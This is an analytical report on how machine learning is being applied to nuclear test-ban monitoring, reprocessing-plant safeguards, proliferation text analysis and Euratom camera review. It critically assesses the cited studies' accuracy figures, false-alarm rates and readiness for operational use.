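Researchers elsewhere have already used real xenon data. *Beta-Gamma coincidence radioxenon spectra classification using the convolution neural network (CNN) technique*, by Azimi, Afarideh and colleagues, including two from the CTBTO, describes a network trained on charts recorded at the IMS station in Charlottesville, Virginia, between 2012 and 2019. In a test on 430 charts, the network found 92% of those with anomalous xenon levels and raised no false alarms. The charts were labelled using the CTBTO's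 own sorting rules, so the network was trained to reproduce the existing system's results from raw data, and the test could not show whether it was better. Anomalous charts also made up more than a quarter of the test set, far more than a station would normally record.

*Radioxenon sample association using a machine learning approach*, by Liljegren, Ringbom and Jansson in Sweden, describes a model trained to judge whether two samples came from the same plume of xenon. It was right 91% of the time. It grouped the samples from 22 months of Swedish measurements into 86 plumes of about 20 samples each. Grouping lets an analyst investigate one release instead of about 20 separate detections.

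### Would better detectors help more?

PNNL has also used machine learning to design the detectors. In *Decision Trees for Optimizing the Minimum Detectable Concentration of Radioxenon Detectors*, Hagen, Loer and colleagues (2021) present an algorithm that divides the range of energies one cut at a time. At each step it makes the cut that most improves the minimum detectable activity, the smallest amount of radioactivity the detector can reliably tell from background. They found that when the background included radon products, very precise energy measurements and finely divided detectors generally added little sensitivity compared with simpler designs.

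That complicates the case for hardware research at the same laboratory, where Ely and colleagues are testing silicon detectors, some with pixels only 15 microns across. They hope to reduce background and detect smaller amounts of xenon. Cooper and colleagues also expected silicon to help, since sharper peaks allow smaller regions of interest. But they noted that the silicon cells available at the time missed more electrons than plastic does, and that the net benefit was hard to predict. Both views could be right if silicon helps more with separating xenon isotopes from each other than with separating xenon from radon. Side-by-side measurements of the same air would settle the question better than simulation.

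### Which station did this spectrum come from?

Most radionuclide stations also draw air through a filter and measure the gamma spectrum of the particles caught on it. Some of the spectra that reach Vienna are wrong because detectors degrade, electronics fail and staff make mistakes. In *Geolocating Particulate Filters from the IMS Based on Machine Learning*, Milbrath, Hagen and Svinth (2025) looked for such errors by training networks to predict which station each spectrum came from. A spectrum that resembles another station's is worth checking.

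Milbrath and colleagues used more than 200,000 real spectra, recorded at 29 IMS stations over five years. They trained neural networks on a random 80% of the spectra and tested them on the rest. One version identified the station that recorded a spectrum, and another predicted its location as a point on the globe. The first had a balanced accuracy of 95%, which is the average of the accuracies for each station, so stations with many spectra do not dominate. In later slides, the researchers gave 97%, without calling it balanced. More than 95% of the predicted locations were within 150 km of the right station. Three types of network, including a transformer, did about equally well.

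The networks identified stations both by the isotopes in the local air and by the electrical quirks of their detectors. Most mistakes were between stations in the same country or region. Electronic faults tended to spread a network's probabilities over many stations, while an unusual mix of isotopes tended to produce a high probability for one wrong station. This difference could help a technician decide whether to check the detector or the air.

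Milbrath and colleagues propose the method for checking data quality, with people reviewing the spectra it flags. It does not detect nuclear explosions, because a network could correctly identify a station by its electronics even if the filter held fresh fission products, and would then raise no alarm. At an error rate of 3%, 200,000 spectra over five years would give reviewers about three to check each day from these 29 stations. That is manageable, but the team did not report how many of the flagged spectra were faulty or how many faulty ones the networks missed.

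The random split probably made the test easier too. Spectra taken by the same detector a few days apart are likely to be very similar, and in many cases one would have ended up in the training set and another in the test set. Training on the first four years and testing on the fifth would be closer to real use. The team warns that changes in detectors or in the expected isotopes could make a model out of date, and that developers often have to start from scratch.

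### Detecting a smaller release from a reactor

A reactor accident can release caesium on airborne particles, which a filter can catch for measurement. The usual analysis counts gamma rays at caesium's known energies and ignores their exact arrival times. In *Improvement of Nuclide Detection through Graph Spectroscopic Analysis Framework*, Rodríguez Fernández, Svinth and Hagen (2025) gave a transformer the energy and arrival time of every detection. NNSA's DNN R&D office supported the work.

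They had a theoretical reason to expect an improvement. Let *Y* be the source of a detection (caesium or background), *E* its energy and *t* its time. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and extra information can never reduce it:

*I*(*E*, *t*; *Y*) ≥ *I*(*E*; *Y*)

The time adds information only if the relative chances of detecting caesium and background change over time. For example, one decay may leave an unstable atom that soon decays again, so the first detection makes a second more likely. Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues hoped that the transformer's attention mechanism would find such links between detections. They also found by calculation that more mutual information does not always mean a lower detection limit, so the theorem does not guarantee a practical gain.

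The team simulated all the detections so that it would know the true source of each one. The simulated release contained equal activities of caesium-134 and caesium-137, roughly as measured around Fukushima, and the background came from natural potassium, uranium and thorium in soil. The transformer processed 1,000 detections at a time and scored each from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be caesium. The team chose the cut-off score that gave the lowest minimum detectable activity. For comparison, the team also counted detections in three caesium peaks and subtracted the background level on either side of each peak.

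The transformer roughly halved the minimum detectable activity when caesium was faint relative to the background. A version that used only the energies did worse in those conditions, so the timing seems to have helped.

Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of up to 75% for the transformer and about 58% for the standard method, but these figures do not match the detection rates they also report. With two classes, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of caesium detections that the model flags and the share of background detections that it leaves unflagged. The transformer flagged close to 25% of the caesium with almost no false positives, which gives (25% + 100%) / 2, or about 62%. The standard method flagged about 10% with no false positives, which gives 55%. The 75% is a maximum, so it may come from different conditions or a different cut-off, but the paper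 does not explain it.

The lower figures still support the main result. If background stays the same, catching 25% of the caesium instead of 10% should cut the minimum detectable activity by a factor of 2.5. A few false positives could plausibly reduce that factor to about two.

The transformer got this result by attending mostly to detections close together in time and using them to estimate the background level. It then adjusted how readily it labelled a detection as caesium, especially at energies just below the main peaks, where many partly absorbed gamma rays register. The team had not intended it to work this way, and it does not seem to have linked related decays at all.

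The simulation gave the model few detections to link. Only about 0.9% of the simulated caesium decays produced more than one detection, against 8.4% for the background, and the team spread the starting times of the decays evenly over the counting period. The team suggests trying radioxenon, which could be a better test of the original idea because its electrons and gamma rays arrive within microseconds of each other. For caesium, the halved detection limit is a promising simulation result, but the model still needs to be tested on a real filter to see whether it works as well with a real background as with a simulated one.

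### What the CTBTO uses

At the CTBTO, machine learning has come closest to routine use in the analysis of seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound signals. In 2025 a working group of the treaty's member states approved NET-VISA, a program that combines signals from the whole network, as the new starting point for analysts' review. NET-VISA uses a Bayesian method, which combines prior estimates of where and how often events occur with the recorded signals to find the set of events that best explains them. Analysts still check the program's list of events before the CTBTO issues its reviewed bulletin, so they have a chance to correct its mistakes.

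The CTBTO's account of its radionuclide software for the same year covers a common method for analysing beta-gamma data from different detectors but does not cover machine learning. PNNL staff describe their tools as unfinished. In *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing*, a slide for a CTBTO panel in September 2025, Archambault presented PNNL's machine learning for coincidence measurements as still in development. At the same conference, Metz and colleagues had not yet settled how to test their models for gamma spectra, and they wrote only of a "possible transition" to operational use.

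PNNL's tools could probably follow NET-VISA's route most easily, because an analyst would still see every result. Milbrath and colleagues' method looks closest to ready, since it already works on real IMS spectra and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes of someone's time. A neural network that measures xenon has to meet a higher standard, because its errors would directly affect the evidence governments use to decide whether a test took place.

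## Can machine learning reveal diverted material or a covert weapons programme?

A reprocessing plant is one of the hardest places to apply safeguards. It dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, usually by a chemical process called PUREX. Once the fuel is dissolved and moving through pipes and tanks, inspectors can no longer count it as they would fuel assemblies. PNNL and Sandia National Laboratories, another Department of Energy laboratory, have tried to use machine learning to detect when some of the plutonium goes missing.

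### Why a large plant is hard to audit

The standard check is a balance. For each period, accountants calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = inputs − outputs − (final inventory − initial inventory)

If nothing is missing, the answer should be zero, but measurement errors mean that it almost never is. Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021), in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, describe a measurement *m* of a true quantity *μ* as

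*m* = *μ*(1 + *S* + *R*)

*R* is random error, which varies from one measurement to the next and shrinks with averaging. *S* is systematic error, for example from a slightly wrong calibration. It stays the same for some time, so repeating the measurement does not reduce it.

Both errors grow with the quantity measured, which is a problem at a large plant. The IAEA wants to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Take an invented plant that separates 8,000 kg a year and whose yearly balance has a standard error *σ* of 1%, or 80 kg. If the alarm threshold allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of detecting a loss *L* is

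*P* = Φ(*L*/*σ* − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a loss of 8 kg this gives 6%, hardly better than the 5% chance of an alarm when nothing is missing. Raising it to 95% would mean cutting the error to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plant's yearly output. Monthly balances would involve smaller quantities and smaller errors, but twelve independent tests a year at 5% each would produce at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years.

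Garcia, Metcalf and colleagues (2012), a team from several national laboratories including PNNL, concluded that it is hard to meet the IAEA's detection goal at large plants through accounting alone. To keep errors small, inspectors rely on destructive analysis, which uses up small samples in a laboratory and is slow and expensive. Large reprocessing plants under IAEA safeguards need an on-site laboratory, which the agency has long wanted to do without, according to Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2020) in *Machine Learning for Unattended Safeguards Monitoring*. The plant's own instruments constantly produce cheaper but less precise data, and the two laboratories hoped that a model could extract more information from these data.

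### Predicting what a normal plant would do

PNNL had already tried a simpler version of this idea on real measurements. Its Multi-Isotope Process Monitor uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the gamma spectra of a plant's solutions. A spectrum that does not fit those patterns may mean that the process has changed. Coble and Meier (2019), in *Monitoring Aqueous Reprocessing Systems for Detection of Facility Misuse*, applied this method to spectra from H-Canyon, a US reprocessing plant, though the diversion scenarios were hypothetical.

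For the newer study, Shoman and colleagues used a Sandia computer model of a PUREX plant. They simulated about 100 operating years of 270 days each, with varying fuel, and recorded the amounts of five isotopes every hour at several points. They added measurement errors to these amounts rather than simulate tens of thousands of full gamma spectra, which would have taken too much computing.

The method has three steps. First, the team trained neural networks to predict what should come out of each of three parts of the plant: the separation columns, an evaporator and a buffer tank. For the columns and the tank, the team used long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which carry information forward from earlier readings. The columns' network uses readings from the previous 200 hours.

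Next, an algorithm called an isolation forest examines the differences between the predictions and the measurements. It picks one of these differences at random, cuts its range at a random point, and repeats this until it has separated one hour's data from the rest. Unusual hours can be separated with fewer cuts. Finally, the system raises an alarm if enough recent hours look unusual, such as 10 of the last 15. None of the steps requires examples of diversion. This helps because nobody could list every way to divert material.

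Shoman and colleagues compared this with Page's trend test, a conventional method that looks for a run of small losses. If *x*ₜ is the balance for period *t*, adjusted for its expected value and error, the test keeps a running score:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

The constant *k* stops ordinary noise from building up, and an alarm sounds when *C*ₜ passes a threshold. The team set both methods to a false-alarm probability of 5% and tried four loss scenarios, from easy to hard. The detection rates are plotted, not listed, but the ranking is clear. The networks beat Page's test under ideal conditions, with plenty of training data, the best alarm threshold, no disturbances in the plant and sensors calibrated against each other. With separately calibrated sensors, which is close to current practice, the networks did worse than Page's test, and very poorly in most scenarios.

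Calibration matters so much because the networks compare readings from different places. If one sensor reads 1% high and the next reads 2% low, about 3% of the material appears to go missing between them, whereas if both read 1% high, the errors cancel. Training data would probably have to come from several measurement campaigns, each with its own calibration errors. A network would learn to treat such discrepancies as normal and could miss a real loss of similar size. Page's test, by contrast, gained little from cross-calibration.

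The networks also needed about 100 plant-years of training data, and in practice roughly twice that because the second step needs its own data. When the team reduced the training data, performance fell most in the harder scenarios. Detection of the most abrupt loss differed by 23% among alarm rules that all gave 5% false alarms. After a simulated disturbance, the predictions did not return to their earlier accuracy, so the networks would need retraining. Shoman and colleagues expected a model trained for one PUREX plant to work badly at another.

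*Neural Assessment Of Non-destructive Assay For Material Accountancy* (Grimes, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes a second version, led by PNNL, that used a transformer. The team trained it on hundreds of simulations, some normal and some with diversion, and tested it on others. Its ability to tell the two apart "often exceeded" that of Page's test, even though Page's test had laboratory sample results. That would be more impressive than the LSTM study's result, but the abstract gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It also omits how the team treated calibration errors, which had decided the outcome of the LSTM study.

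Ashby (2023), then the laboratory's director, wrote in a newspaper column, *How PNNL Is Using Machine Learning To Detect Nuclear Threats*, that the transformer could also show which part of the plant looked most abnormal. He called the early results promising but the technique "not ready for deployment". Benjamin Wilson, a PNNL analyst and former IAEA inspector who worked on both versions, had given a fair reading of the results in 2022, when he told PNNL it was "unlikely that this approach would be used in the near future". Shoman and Honnold also acknowledged in *The Power of Priors*, Sandia's later report on enrichment plants, that methods trained without examples of diversion had struggled.

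### Can inspectors trust the operator's data?

Most of the cheap data comes from instruments that belong to the plant's operator, whom inspectors are checking. This is partly why the IAEA makes little use of it. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing*, Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022) studied whether machine learning could recognise falsified readings. They assumed that inspectors could authenticate some of the instruments and used example plant data to estimate how hard it would be to hide an activity from a model that compares many kinds of measurement.

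The approach makes sense because the instruments all measure the same physical process, so false readings from some should conflict with true readings from the others. It could also help the IAEA choose which instruments to authenticate. But the abstract contains no detection rates. Readings in a real plant also often disagree for innocent reasons, such as a failing sensor, so a method for detecting falsified data would need a low false-alarm rate.

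### How many alarms would be real?

Diversion is presumably very rare, so even a good detector could have low precision. If *p* is the share of monitored periods with a diversion, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the precision is

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose that one monitored period in 1,000 contains a diversion, and that a model detects 95% of diversions and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal periods. Over 1,000 periods, it would raise about 11 alarms, and only about one would be real. At the 5% false-alarm rate in Shoman and colleagues' study, it would raise about 51, and still only about one would be real.

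Ten wasted samples may be acceptable if inspectors use the model only to choose where to sample next. Ten false alarms would be much more serious if each led to a formal accusation against a state. If a second, independent test had the same 95% and 1% rates, about 90% of the cases that triggered both alarms would be real, though the two tests together would catch only 90% of diversions. Machine learning therefore looks more useful for directing laboratory analysis than for replacing it.

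### Looking for early signs in text

A state that builds a secret plant will not give inspectors its process data, so analysts look for other clues, including scientific papers, patents and trade records. There is far more of this material than they can read. PNNL's early tools for this work predate today's large language models and are now mainly of historical interest.

One of them, AJAX (Artificial Judgement Assistance from teXt), answered questions about nuclear topics and returned a passage as evidence. It used BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words. To test whether BERT could learn new information, the team planted invented sentences in Wikipedia passages, including some that linked nuclear equipment to particular people or places. The team then trained BERT further on the altered text and had it complete sentences. When asked where a bellows seal was made, the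 original model gave "Mt" as its top answer, with a probability of 13%, while the retrained model gave the planted answer, Boston, with 84%.

The evidence came from a separate search for the passage most similar to the question. The test used 85 questions and 160 altered passages, 32 of which contained the right answer to any given question, so a random pick would have been correct 20% of the time. A simple method that matches words and gives more weight to rare ones found a correct passage every time. A search using BERT's own representation of the text succeeded 27% of the time, and one using a version of BERT designed for comparing sentences succeeded 82% of the time.

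Megha Subramanian, one of AJAX's developers, told PNNL that it was critical to know where information came from. AJAX only partly achieved this, because it found a passage that could support an answer, not necessarily the one from which the model had learned it. Retrieval-augmented generation is now a more common approach. A program first finds relevant documents, and the language model then writes an answer based on them. The analyst can check the answer against the documents, although the answer can still misrepresent them.

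PNNL also built NukeLM, a BERT-style model that it trained further on 1.5 million abstracts from a Department of Energy database. *Applying Natural Language Processing Techniques to International Safeguards* describes a session where three national laboratories demonstrated five text tools, including NukeLM. The model sorted papers by whether they concerned the nuclear fuel cycle. In one comparison with identical settings, the extra training raised F1 only from 0.950 to 0.957. The general-purpose model already did this well, which counts against the view at the sponsor's 2021 workshop that purely data-driven methods fail in this field. But recognising a paper about the fuel cycle is far easier than recognising a weapons programme, since most such papers describe legitimate work.

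Other projects sought evidence that bears more directly on intentions. EXPERT combined public sources in many languages to track who has expertise relevant to nuclear weapons and how that expertise spreads. *Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information* (Glenski, Ayton and colleagues, 2022) presented EXPERT as a supplement to traditional nonproliferation work that could also forecast changes.

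PNNL has also described a project that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a state's aims. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a goal and learns which actions achieve it. The inverse method starts from the actions and works out which goal would best explain them. The project's actions are traces in technical publications and patents, and its output is the probability over time that a state is pursuing each of several goals. One common way to calculate this is Bayes' rule:

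*P*(goal | actions) ∝ *P*(actions | goal) × *P*(goal)

Nuclear technology has many peaceful uses, so most single clues are weak evidence of a weapons programme. Suppose an analyst starts with a 1% probability that a state wants a weapon, then sees a kind of research that is twice as likely if the state does want one. The probability rises only to about 2%. Five independent clues of the same strength would raise it to about 24%. But five papers from one research group are not independent, and software that treated them as independent would greatly overestimate the probability.

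The team planned to check its results against expert opinion. This could show whether the software reaches the same conclusions as experts, but not whether those conclusions are correct. There have been too few weapons programmes for a convincing test, and the public record of them is incomplete because states keep them secret.

These projects used models that are small by today's standards. The same NNSA office that funded NukeLM now also supports much broader models, including those of the Steel Thread project. Larger models can handle more languages and longer arguments, so they should be much better at finding and summarising relevant papers. Inferring a government's intentions from those papers would still be hard, because the evidence is ambiguous.

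### What outside experts think

Published assessments are mostly optimistic about AI for detecting proliferation, but they rest largely on expert judgement. The National Academies committee wrote in 2023 that advanced data analysis had "the potential to facilitate earlier proliferation detection", but it did not measure any benefit. It expected data availability to be the limiting factor, because developers were building their methods on unusually rich data from US test sites. The committee recommended funding projects for longer than the usual three years and building a shared supply of data across government agencies. It thought this supply might be able to support the research after about five years, or around 2028.

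The State Department's International Security Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, was more enthusiastic the same year. According to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster*, the board wrote that new methods could reveal "subtle clues" to a change in a foreign programme's capability or even its strategic intent, and it urged the department to use AI for early detection. The article mentions ongoing research but no measured improvement. PNNL's text projects provide the least support for the claim about intent.

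The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) summarises a workshop at which 30 outside experts advised the agency's staff. It reports that AI already helps to find and prioritise open-source information and to review surveillance footage, but gives no figures for time saved or errors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review, *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (2024), describes the IAEA as using AI on satellite images and scientific publications. Its abstract gives no figures either, and warns that people could use AI to fake information, including satellite images.

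The workshop report advises the IAEA to start small, prefer simple models where they work, and build its own tests for satellite-image analysis. It also says that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Some of its technical reasons, such as the statement that AI "does not reason", look dated given how much models have improved since January 2025. The case for human control would still hold without them, because a finding against a state has serious political consequences and governments will want a person to be answerable for it.

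Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that better detection is only half of the picture, because AI may also help states to build weapons secretly. They define a relative advantage index:

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

*P* is the ability of proliferators to avoid detection, and *D* is the ability of others to detect them. A positive index favours the proliferators. Allison and Herzog start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, reflecting a common view that detectors are well ahead. They assume that *P* grows quickly and smoothly because companies have commercial reasons to improve general-purpose AI. They assume that *D* grows in occasional jumps after crises, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme, which led to the Additional Protocol.

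The starting values are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog say the model is not meant to predict anything. If proliferators gained 10 points a year on detectors, the initial gap of 30 would close in three years, but at 3 points a year it would take ten. Nobody has measured either rate. Allison and Herzog also discuss Montgomery's objection that states often struggle to absorb new technology into a nuclear programme. They reply that AI is different because it is widely available and can substitute for some scarce expertise. AI may help with knowledge, but a weapon also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either usually requires facilities that are hard to hide. The argument about institutions is stronger, because inspectors cannot benefit from even a good detection tool during the years it waits for approval.

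### A tool that inspectors are starting to use

European inspectors have moved faster in adopting AI for a narrower task, reviewing camera footage. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority, has cameras in nuclear installations across the EU, and its inspectors review thousands of hours of footage. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has developed a tool that picks out periods when something relevant may have happened. According to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool can cut the number of events that need close manual review from 700 in six months to 11. Euratom was rolling it out across the EU in May 2026.

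This saving was measured on real footage, and none of the broader assessments includes such a measurement. The task also suits machine learning much better than the one PNNL and Sandia attempted, because cameras supply plenty of ordinary footage, inspectors can label the movements that matter, and the tool doesn't need examples of diversion. An inspector still examines whatever the tool selects and decides what it means, much as CTBTO analysts do with NET-VISA's list of events.

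The weak point is the 689 events that no longer get the same attention. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still spots everything that matters, but the centre has not published a miss rate or the number of relevant events in its tests. The number of events matters because a small test can't rule out misses, even with a perfect score. If the tool had found all of 100 relevant events, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%.
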